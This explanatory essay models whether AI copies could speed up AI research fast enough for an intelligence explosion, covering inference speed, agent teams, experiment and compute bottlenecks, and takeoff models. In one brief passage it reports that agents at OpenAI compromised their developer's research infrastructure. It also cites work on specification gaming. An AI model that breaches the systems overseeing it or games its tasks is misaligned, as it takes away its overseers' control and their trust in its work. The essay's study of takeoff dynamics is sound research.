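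A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the developer splits it across a group of chips, which have to exchange partial results many times for every token. Running a single copy would waste the group, so the developer uses batching, in which the chips read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for many copies. Each added copy takes only a little more chip time, but in a large batch this adds up and every copy writes more slowly.

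The time a copy needs for one token is then roughly

*t = (W + bK) / (nM) + d*

Here *W* is the size of the model, *b* is the number of copies in the batch, and *K* is the size of the working notes that the chips keep for each copy. The group has *n* chips, each with memory bandwidth *M*, and *d* is the delay from exchanging results. The table is based on a 500-gigabyte model, 5 gigabytes of notes per copy, H100 chips and a delay of 5 milliseconds. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular company's model.

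| Chips | Copies running | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 103 | 103 |
| 32 | 64 | 79 | 5,060 |
| 32 | 256 | 46 | 11,850 |
| 320 in one group | 64 | 173 | 11,100 |
| 320 in ten groups | 640 | 79 | 50,600 |

Suppose a developer running 64 copies on 32 chips expands to 320 chips. Splitting them into ten separate groups of 32 gives ten times the copies and ten times the output. Spreading the original 64 copies over one group of 320 makes each copy only 2.2 times as fast. Extra chips shorten the reading time but not the 5-millisecond delay, so no number of H100s could push a copy past 200 tokens a second. In practice the delay tends to grow with the group, because results have to pass through more cables and switches.

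### From chips to workers

Suppose the roughly 220,000 chips at the Colossus 1 data centre were all H100s, and a developer used them all for inference in groups of 32, with each group serving 64 copies of a model. The 6,875 groups would serve 440,000 copies, which together would write about 35 million tokens a second.

Converting tokens into a number of workers requires a rough estimate of how many tokens the AI needs to do an hour of a human researcher's work, including dead ends. If it needs a million, and the copies do work of the same quality without pausing, they would complete about 21 million hours of research a week, equal to the output of about 525,000 people working 40 hours each. The token estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With 100,000 tokens per hour of work, the total would be 5.3 million people, and with ten million it would be 53,000.

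The estimate for the number of copies is more certain. On these figures, the twenty thousand copies in the opening story would need only 10,000 chips. But the developer in the story also doubled their speed, which would take about 100,000 chips in groups of 320, so most of the hardware would be used to increase speed.

### What speed costs in practice

AI companies already charge more to run a model faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a standard price of $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI's fast mode has the same terms.

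A fast copy costs about five times as much per hour as an ordinary one, because each token costs twice as much and the copy writes 2.5 times as many. An ordinary copy that writes 80 tokens a second without a break costs about $11.50 an hour in output. In fast mode it could write 200 tokens a second and would cost about $58. For that money, a customer could run five ordinary copies, which would write 400 tokens a second in total, twice as many as the fast copy, though the fast copy would finish a single piece of work sooner. A customer with ten times the budget for one ordinary copy could run ten ordinary copies or two fast ones, but couldn't buy one copy that runs ten times as fast at any listed price.

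A developer running its own model pays the cost of the chips instead of the list price, so its trade-off may differ. It can use smaller batches, which give each copy more of each chip's time. It can also use a small model to predict the next few tokens and have the large one check them all while reading its parameters only once. This works well when the text is predictable, but wrong predictions waste computation.

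Different hardware can raise the limit. The chip company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. It reads that memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. A 500-gigabyte model would need at least twelve of these wafers, which would read its parameters in a few millionths of a second. Nearly all the remaining time would go to arithmetic and passing results between wafers.

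Speed also improves from one model to the next. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A developer would need about thirteen gains of that size in a row to make a copy run thirty times as fast.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a developer can use more compute on a question by letting the model write more. In 2024 OpenAI published a chart showing that its first reasoning model, o1, improved from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent on a mathematics competition when given a hundred times the inference compute. The second tenfold increase added about as many points as the first but took ten times as much additional compute.

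A more recent comparison suggests that spending more on each task can bring little improvement. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70 percent on a programming test at $8.23 a task, while Claude Fable 5 with its reasoning set to the maximum scored 70.5 percent at $17.32, about twice the cost. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show what either would gain from thinking longer.

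Long reasoning also takes time, which a developer in a hurry is trying to save. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 got the top score on the firm's main index, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the typical competitor. A fast mode could cut the 45 minutes to 18 at best. Much of the speed a developer buys may therefore go towards offsetting the models' longer thinking.

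Returns can still be substantial over several days. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect, a company that rents out compute, had 18 models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard. Fable 5 got the best result, reaching 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days. On the company's scale, the first result closed about 41 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and the second closed 82 percent. Fable 5 therefore took nearly nine times as long to get twice as far. It spent some of that time running experiments, which faster thinking wouldn't have shortened.

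### Can many copies work on one job?

If a developer has a thousand separate problems, a thousand copies can work on them without ever communicating. It is harder to use them all on one problem. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split between *n* workers and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

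When 90 percent of the work can be split among copies, a thousand copies finish it about ten times as fast as one, and a million are barely faster than a thousand. When 99 percent can be split, a thousand copies finish it 91 times as fast as one. These figures leave out the time copies spend coordinating, so real teams usually do worse.

Measurements of how well teams of AI agents perform vary widely. An agent is a copy that can use tools, for instance to edit files and run programs. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos agents wrote large programs three times as fast as one agent, according to the newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a third of a programming job has to happen in order, no team can finish it more than three times as fast as one agent. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, which covered 180 configurations, found that a team can do much better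 or much worse than a single agent, depending on how it is set up. According to a summary by the software company Unblocked, teams improved performance by 81 percent on tasks that could be split, and reduced it by up to 70 percent on tasks in which each step depended on the last.

Agents can also organise themselves badly. In an early version of its research tool, Anthropic saw agents create 50 helpers to answer simple questions. Cognition, the maker of the programming agent Devin, reports that people who use many agents are soon held up by managing, planning and reviewing. More agents produce more work to check, although some users now let other agents do part of the checking.

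Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly add speed and help much less with problems that are too hard for one agent. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as the team grows, though he admits that there is less data than he would like. He mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction, since many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

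### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Two very large mathematical projects in 2026 show how much a team of agents can do under good conditions. The first concerned Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians wanted to formalise it, which means writing every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. They expected this to take years.

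Anthropic did it in 11 days in August, with dozens of agents that wrote about six billion tokens. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers linked to Columbia University's DAPLab (2026).

Prove2Me keeps a map of the statements the proof needs and how they depend on one another. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on. Agents can divide the work because they can use a statement before anyone has proved it, as long as someone eventually does. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work. Lean checks each proof automatically, so an agent can rely on another agent's proof without reading it.

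Lean can't determine whether a statement is worth proving, so an agent might spend hours on a false one. Other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 29,500 by the end. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents still planned on one to three weeks to finish one major part, but they finished it that evening.

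Because the pieces were independent, the agents duplicated a lot of work. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and the agents restated one basic lemma in over 300 files. Adding more agents also couldn't shorten some of the work. The agents couldn't complete the final theorem until they finished the slowest branch of the proof, at ten o'clock on the last night. The team spent the next two days recompiling everything and building it as a single project. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

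The project probably had enough chips to run the model. Six billion tokens in 11 days is about 6,300 a second, which two of the 32-chip groups in the table could have generated. More money would have helped only if the company had known how to keep more agents busy.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, by November, 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they shared notes and claimed tasks in an ordinary database. They used a third as many tokens, or about $80,000 of output at the public price. The result doesn't show how much a larger team helps, because the agents also ran on a newer model. They started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team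 had already proved.

The agents in the second run averaged only about 19 tokens a second each. They presumably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, other tools or one another, and faster text generation would not have shortened those waits. Adding agents also took more memory, disk space and processing power. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, one or another of these ran out, and it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. It therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

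### The classification of finite simple groups

The second project was larger. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and about 100 mathematicians wrote roughly 15,000 pages to prove that the list of these groups is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of agents formalised the whole proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

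The agents started from a blueprint that divided the published proof into about a hundred milestones, but they still had to deal with surprises. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* a problem in one of the published arguments, which their proof avoids by another route. The paper also lists 31 human contributors, so this was less a test of agents working alone than the Fermat runs.

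In both projects, people had already found a proof and broken it into thousands of steps, and a computer could check each step within minutes or hours. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project with some of the same advantages. For about $20,000, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had a clear test, which was whether the compiler could compile the Linux operating system. A research project with no known route and no quick test would be harder to divide, and much AI research is of this kind.

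### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They chose these numbers to make their definition of fully automated AI research concrete. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 copies, which together would do 900 times as much thinking per hour as the researchers they replaced.

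A leading developer could easily run 30,000 copies. With the settings in the table's second row, that would take 15,000 chips, about 7 percent of the number at Colossus 1.

The speed is much harder to judge. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second, so a copy that produces 79 tokens a second writes about 24 times as fast as people talk. By that measure, 30 times human speed is close to what current chips can do. But people solve many problems without putting every step into words, while a model may write pages of reasoning. At 79 tokens a second, a copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person only if it can do an hour of human work in about 9,500 tokens, and it is slower than a person if it needs a million.

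The Fermat project gives a rough idea of the true figure for one kind of work. Suppose people would have needed 20 years of combined full-time work, or about 40,000 hours, to formalise the proof. In that case, the first team of agents used about 150,000 tokens for each hour people would have needed, and a copy writing 79 tokens a second would work at about twice human speed. The 20 years are a guess, and 100 years would imply nearly ten times human speed. Either way, most of the project's advantage over people seems to have come from dozens of agents working day and night.

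Davidson and Houlden expect speed to grow much less than the number of copies. They cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a developer with a million times as much effective compute might run a thousand times as many copies, each considerably more capable but only four times as fast. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The company with 30,000 copies would then have 30 million, running at 120 times human speed instead of 30.

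They also allow for "stepping on toes", the economists' term for researchers getting in one another's way when they work at the same time. Their model raises total research effort to a power *λ*. If *λ* were 0.5, a hundred times the effort in parallel would count for only ten times as much. So 900 copies at human speed wouldn't be equivalent to 30 copies at 30 times human speed, even though they would do the same amount of thinking. The 30 fast copies could complete a month of consecutive steps in a day, as long as they didn't have to wait for experiments. The 900 slower copies would need the full month if they couldn't divide the steps among themselves. A sudden injection of money can buy the slower copies, rather than the fast ones.

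## Would more machine labour produce a better AI within days?

The developer in the opening story starts its twenty thousand copies on a Wednesday and has a better AI by the weekend. The copies could write a huge amount of code in that time, but their ideas also have to work in experiments, and the developer then has to train a model that uses them. Neither step gets much faster just because the researchers think faster. A developer might still get some improvements within days, because some need no long training run.

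### From an idea to a new model

Suppose researchers think of a better way to train language models. They write the code and try it on a tiny model, then on larger ones, because a method that helps a small model may do little for a big one. If it still works, they use it in pretraining, the long training run in which a new model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Then the developer tests the model and releases it.

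| Step | Rough duration in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idea and code | Hours to days |
| Small experiment | Seconds to days |
| Large experiment | 1 to 10 days |
| Pretraining a leading model | 3 to 4 months |
| Post-training | Days for a small change, months for a major one |
| Final testing and staged release | About 2 weeks or more |

Developers publish few of these figures, so several rows are rough guesses. The shortest experiments take seconds. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, for example, models shorten the training of a small image-recognition network on a single chip. The row for large experiments assumes a test that uses 1 percent of the compute of a 100-day pretraining run. Such a test takes one day on all the run's chips or ten days on a tenth of them.

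The pretraining figure comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum thread that gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs. For the last row, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to selected partners on 26 June. OpenAI published the safety documentation, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 13 days later. It presumably also did a lot of testing before June.

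Even if the copies came up with ideas and wrote code instantly, a ten-day experiment, a 100-day run and 13 days of staged release would take about four months, not much less than the five to six months that gw infers between two recent generations of OpenAI's models. Some research takes much longer to reach a product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

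A developer can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, so a slow release delays the revenue but not the research. Skipping the tests is riskier. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

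The copies could try to shorten training itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves about every six months. Cutting a 100-day run to three days this way alone would take a 33-fold improvement, or about two and a half years of progress at that rate. Forethought argues that these gains would shorten both experiments and training runs as an intelligence explosion went on, so the delay might shrink from one generation to the next. But the copies would need to make most of those gains before the first three-day run.

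### What could improve within days?

Changing a model's instructions, memory and tools requires no training and can greatly improve its performance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test in the ARC series of puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after a change to the surrounding software, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The original software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing this fault, which a developer can do only once.

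Inference software can also improve quickly, since engineers can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster and still gives the same answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, which is cheap to check, and less with the basic design of models, where a proper test may require an expensive training run.

They also explain why such a fast improvement may turn out to be a short "growth spurt". If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of labour can make it more than twice as efficient. Similarly, if two processes each use half of a developer's compute and the copies cut one's use to zero, the developer's overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other process.

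Short further training, known as post-training, offers more. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual post-training techniques often improved a model as much as five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundred times. Those gains applied to particular kinds of task, but a gain in programming alone might matter a lot for AI research. An AI can already do some post-training by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did so from a fairly vague prompt. However, Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the same family, so Sol wasn't producing its own successor.

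Post-training can greatly improve a model without repeating pretraining, the longest step, but so far large improvements have taken months or years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were released eleven months apart. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining.

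### Ten times the workers

Doubling the number of researchers usually doesn't double the pace of research. Some pursue the same idea without knowing it. Others take up weaker ideas because colleagues are already working on the best ones, or start work that next week's results will show to be pointless. Davidson and Houlden measure this penalty with an exponent, *λ*, where output rises as labour to the power *λ*.

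With *λ* = 0.5, the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of workers, so ten times as many workers do research about 3.2 times as fast. The last column of the table shows how much labour would be needed to do six months of research in one week, which means working 26 times as fast.

| *λ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Labour needed for 26 times the pace |
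|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 26 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 105 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 676 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | About 52,000 times |

No one knows the right value for AI research. If it is close to 1, a developer could get the extra labour by moving chips from other work to running copies, but if it is 0.3, even taking over every AI chip in the world probably wouldn't be enough.

In August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of its research organisation worked, according to the company's September report. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times its human labour, which at *λ* = 0.5 would have doubled the pace. The true gain was probably smaller, since people still had to direct and correct the agents.

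A short deadline also increases the penalty. If each experiment takes two days, a developer can finish only three in sequence within a week. With more copies, it can try more variations at each stage, but it still has to wait two days to find out which worked.

### Do extra copies have to wait for chips?

The table treats labour as the only input to research, but AI research also uses a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If better thinking can't replace experiments, a developer with many more copies of its AI will have more ideas than it has the compute to test.

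Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Let *L* be labour and *K* the compute for experiments, each measured relative to its present amount. If both matter equally at the start, total research effort is

*F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of *K* and *L*. Above 1, labour can substitute for experiments fairly well. For example, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Below 1, the two are complements, and more labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. At *σ* = 0.5, even infinitely many copies would only double research effort.

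Copies and experiments also use the same pool of chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for research, with 10,000 running copies and 90,000 running experiments. If it moves 40,000 chips from experiments to copies, it has five times as much labour as before but only 56 percent as much experimental compute. The table compares this with getting more chips, before any penalty for parallel work.

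| Change | *σ* near 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the copies, same experiments | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 40,000 chips moved from experiments to copies | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 times both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first row matches the opening story, where the developer goes from one thousand copies to twenty thousand. If *σ* is 0.5, its research effort less than doubles. Moving existing chips doesn't speed up research at that value, and slows it at lower values.

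New money helps most when it pays for more of both. But the chips a developer can rent quickly may be spread across many small data centres, which suit running copies and small experiments much better than large experiments. A sudden purchase would then move the developer towards the first row of the table rather than the last.

### Has the balance already shifted?

People who doubt the bottleneck point out that, by one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If *σ* had been 0.5 throughout and the two inputs had started equally important, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago, and doubling compute today would raise research effort by less than 0.01%. AI developers keep spending heavily on compute for experiments, so they clearly don't believe this.

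Defenders of the bottleneck argument answer that the number of near-frontier experiments matters more than raw compute. These are experiments that use a reasonable fraction of the compute that goes into a leading model. If each one takes 1 percent of the compute of a full training run, a developer with enough research compute for ten full runs can do a thousand of them. If its research compute and its training runs both become a thousand times larger, it can still do only a thousand. By this measure, experiments haven't become much more plentiful, so the growth of raw compute is little evidence of whether labour can replace them.

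The size of an experiment matters because some algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might make a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient, but one with 100,000 times the compute four times as efficient. Researchers who tried it only on small models might discard it. Davidson nevertheless expects this to be only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion driven by software, because he thinks companies already measure their progress over periods too short for compute to grow much.

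A thought experiment counts against a strict bottleneck of either kind. If a company had OpenAI's chips but its researchers all thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's, it would surely make much slower progress. It would then be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly human speed. AI companies also pay very high salaries while buying as many chips as they can, so they apparently expect to gain from more of either. So it is hard to believe that extra labour would be useless, but its benefits could still run out at a few times the present pace.

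Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies use 2 percent more compute per employee when the price of compute relative to salaries falls by 1 percent, *σ* is 2.

They estimated *σ* at 2.58 using raw compute, which would make labour a good substitute for experiments. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The developer could therefore belong in either the first or the last column of the table, depending on which measure is used.

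Neither estimate is very reliable. Each rests on 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but a 27-fold gap shows that outsiders know little about how much compute goes to research. The one-third assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant.

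Newer work hasn't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour but leaves the bottleneck in experimental compute to future research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Asking them would cost little, but managers who want a bigger budget might give unreliable answers.

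### How well did AI do research in 2026?

All of this assumes that a copy can replace a human researcher. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

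| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13 percent | 35 percent |

This is fast improvement over seven months, but people still have a lot to do. A project of fifty tasks from the first row would need human help about 27 times. If the tasks came one after another and each intervention took two hours, the interventions would take up 54 hours of the project, or about a third of a week. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether those tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

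The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code. The lower figure weakens the case for a fast loop, because better inference software is among the few improvements a developer could hope to get within days. The agents may still be very useful for writing that software, since engineers can test several attempts and keep the one that works.

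Prime Intellect's competition to train a small model in fewer steps left more room for invention. Fable 5 made large gains over several days, but no model found a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined techniques similar to those in published research. So a few days of machine labour can already be valuable when the goal is clear and scoring is automatic. There is much less evidence that it produces the kind of new ideas that would make the next generation of AI far better.

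Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without an automatic score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents two questions from human research that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original researchers reviewed both papers and rejected them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in similar ways. MINT Research says that members of the team recorded their predictions before the runs. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have preferred the approach they took themselves. Still, a developer gains little from an agent that writes a paper in a few days if experts then reject it.

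The companies' accounts are mixed. Anthropic said in June, according to The Decoder, that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. In July it had judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

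### Is progress already speeding up?

OpenAI's models have also improved faster since February 2026, as measured by pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

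AI labour may not be the main cause of the acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a lot of unused compute at once. In that case the acceleration was largely a one-off jump and will fade when the backlog runs out. This seems at least as plausible as a feedback loop, and the loss figures alone can't show which explanation is right. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, updated since) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic. Its models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have just started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

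The measurement has its own problems. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small. Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss could therefore miss some of the improvements that a developer might make fastest.

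According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. For a developer trying to complete the loop in days, the most valuable discovery would be a way to train a leading model in a few days instead of a few months.

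## How fast could the whole loop run?

If all five steps of the loop work, its speed depends on how much each dollar of compute earns and how long the next chips take to arrive. Published models of AI progress cover more than this, including research, automation and the wider economy, but several leave out the wait for chips. A simple equation shows how much that wait matters.

### An illustration: growth with a delivery delay

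This equation is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published model. Suppose each dollar of installed compute yields *m* dollars a year. The developer spends all of that on new compute, which starts working after a delay of *L* years. It paid for the chips arriving today *L* years ago, out of what a smaller stock was then earning. If the stock grows at a constant rate *g*, that rate must satisfy

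*g = m · e^(−gL)*

and the stock doubles every 0.69/*g* years. The table gives the doubling time for three values of *m*.

| *m* | No delay | One-week delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.5 months | 11.8 months | 14.7 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 2.2 months | 4.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 36 | 1 week | 11 days | About 2 months | 3.2 months |

When *m* is 1, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from about 8 months to 12, and a one-year delay lengthens it to 15. The same delay slows a fast loop by a much larger factor. A developer with an *m* of 36 would double its compute every week if chips arrived instantly, but only about every two months if they took half a year.

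The developer would need an *m* of 72 to double its stock every week with a one-week delay, and an *m* of about 2.5 billion with a six-month delay. The stock would double 26 times during those six months, so the developer would have to pay for each delivery out of the earnings of a stock 67 million times smaller than the one it had when the delivery arrived.

These values are easier to judge as earnings per chip. Colossus 1 cost about $47,000 per H100-equivalent. For an *m* of 36, each H100-equivalent would have to earn about $190 an hour, more than sixty times the $3 hourly rent assumed earlier. For an *m* of 2.5 billion, each would have to earn more than $100 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

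Anthropic's *m* seems to be a little under 1. By Kahn's figures, the company earned about $1.35 in the first half of 2026 for each dollar it spent on compute. Renting a chip for a year at $3 an hour costs about 56 percent of what each chip at Colossus 1 cost, so each dollar of installed compute would bring in about 76 cents a year before Anthropic paid any staff. Investors can raise *m* by adding their own money. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would require an *m* of about 2.8 if chips took six months to arrive.

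The equation describes a loop that has been running for some time, so it overstates how fast compute would grow just after a sudden start. If a breakthrough suddenly made every chip ten times as profitable, the developer could place bigger orders immediately. But until the first of those orders arrived, it could add only the chips it had already ordered and whatever compute it could take over from other users.

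The equation also leaves out depreciation. If a fifth of the stock wore out each year, doubling with an *m* of 1 and no delay would take about 10 months instead of 8. The equation leaves out price increases too. A developer that buys a large share of the world's chips pays more for each, which lowers *m*. Finally, the equation holds *m* constant, although a better AI should earn more from the same chip. This last simplification matters most, because with a constant *m* the growth rate can be high but never rises.

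Suppose instead that *m* starts at 1 and rises with the square root of the developer's compute. If chips arrived instantly, the formula would give infinite compute after two years. With a six-month delay, the developer would have less than six times its original compute after those two years, assuming it had been ordering at a steady rate beforehand. Growth would still accelerate, but compute could never become infinite, because the developer has already ordered everything that will arrive in the next six months. A loop that improves only software has no delivery delay, which is why Shulman could hold hardware fixed in his 2008 model and still get an explosion.

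### Davidson's model of 2023

An early formal model of the whole cycle appeared in 2023. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

*effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent*

If software becomes twice as efficient, chips do twice as much computation per dollar and the budget triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. In the model, investment increases all three. As AI improves, it also automates some of the research on software and chips, and some of the rest of the economy, which leaves more money for the next training run.

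Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly the world would cover that distance:

- A rough calculation with human investment alone gave about 8 years.
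- A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gave about 12 years.
- Adding automation by AI brought this down to about 5 years.
- Running the model many times with different assumptions gave a median of about 3 years.

Automation therefore cut the time by more than half. But that figure combines faster software research, faster chip research and a richer economy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinvested money.

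The fastest runs are the most relevant to a sudden jump, but only 1 percent of all runs took less than about 0.3 years, or nearly four months. Takeoffs of under a year mostly happened when the required increase in effective compute was small and the largest training run was using only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could achieve most of the increase just by spending more. AI had also often automated much of AI research by the time the takeoff began. OpenAI, with perhaps 7 percent of the world's compute, has far less room to scale up this way than the developers in those runs.

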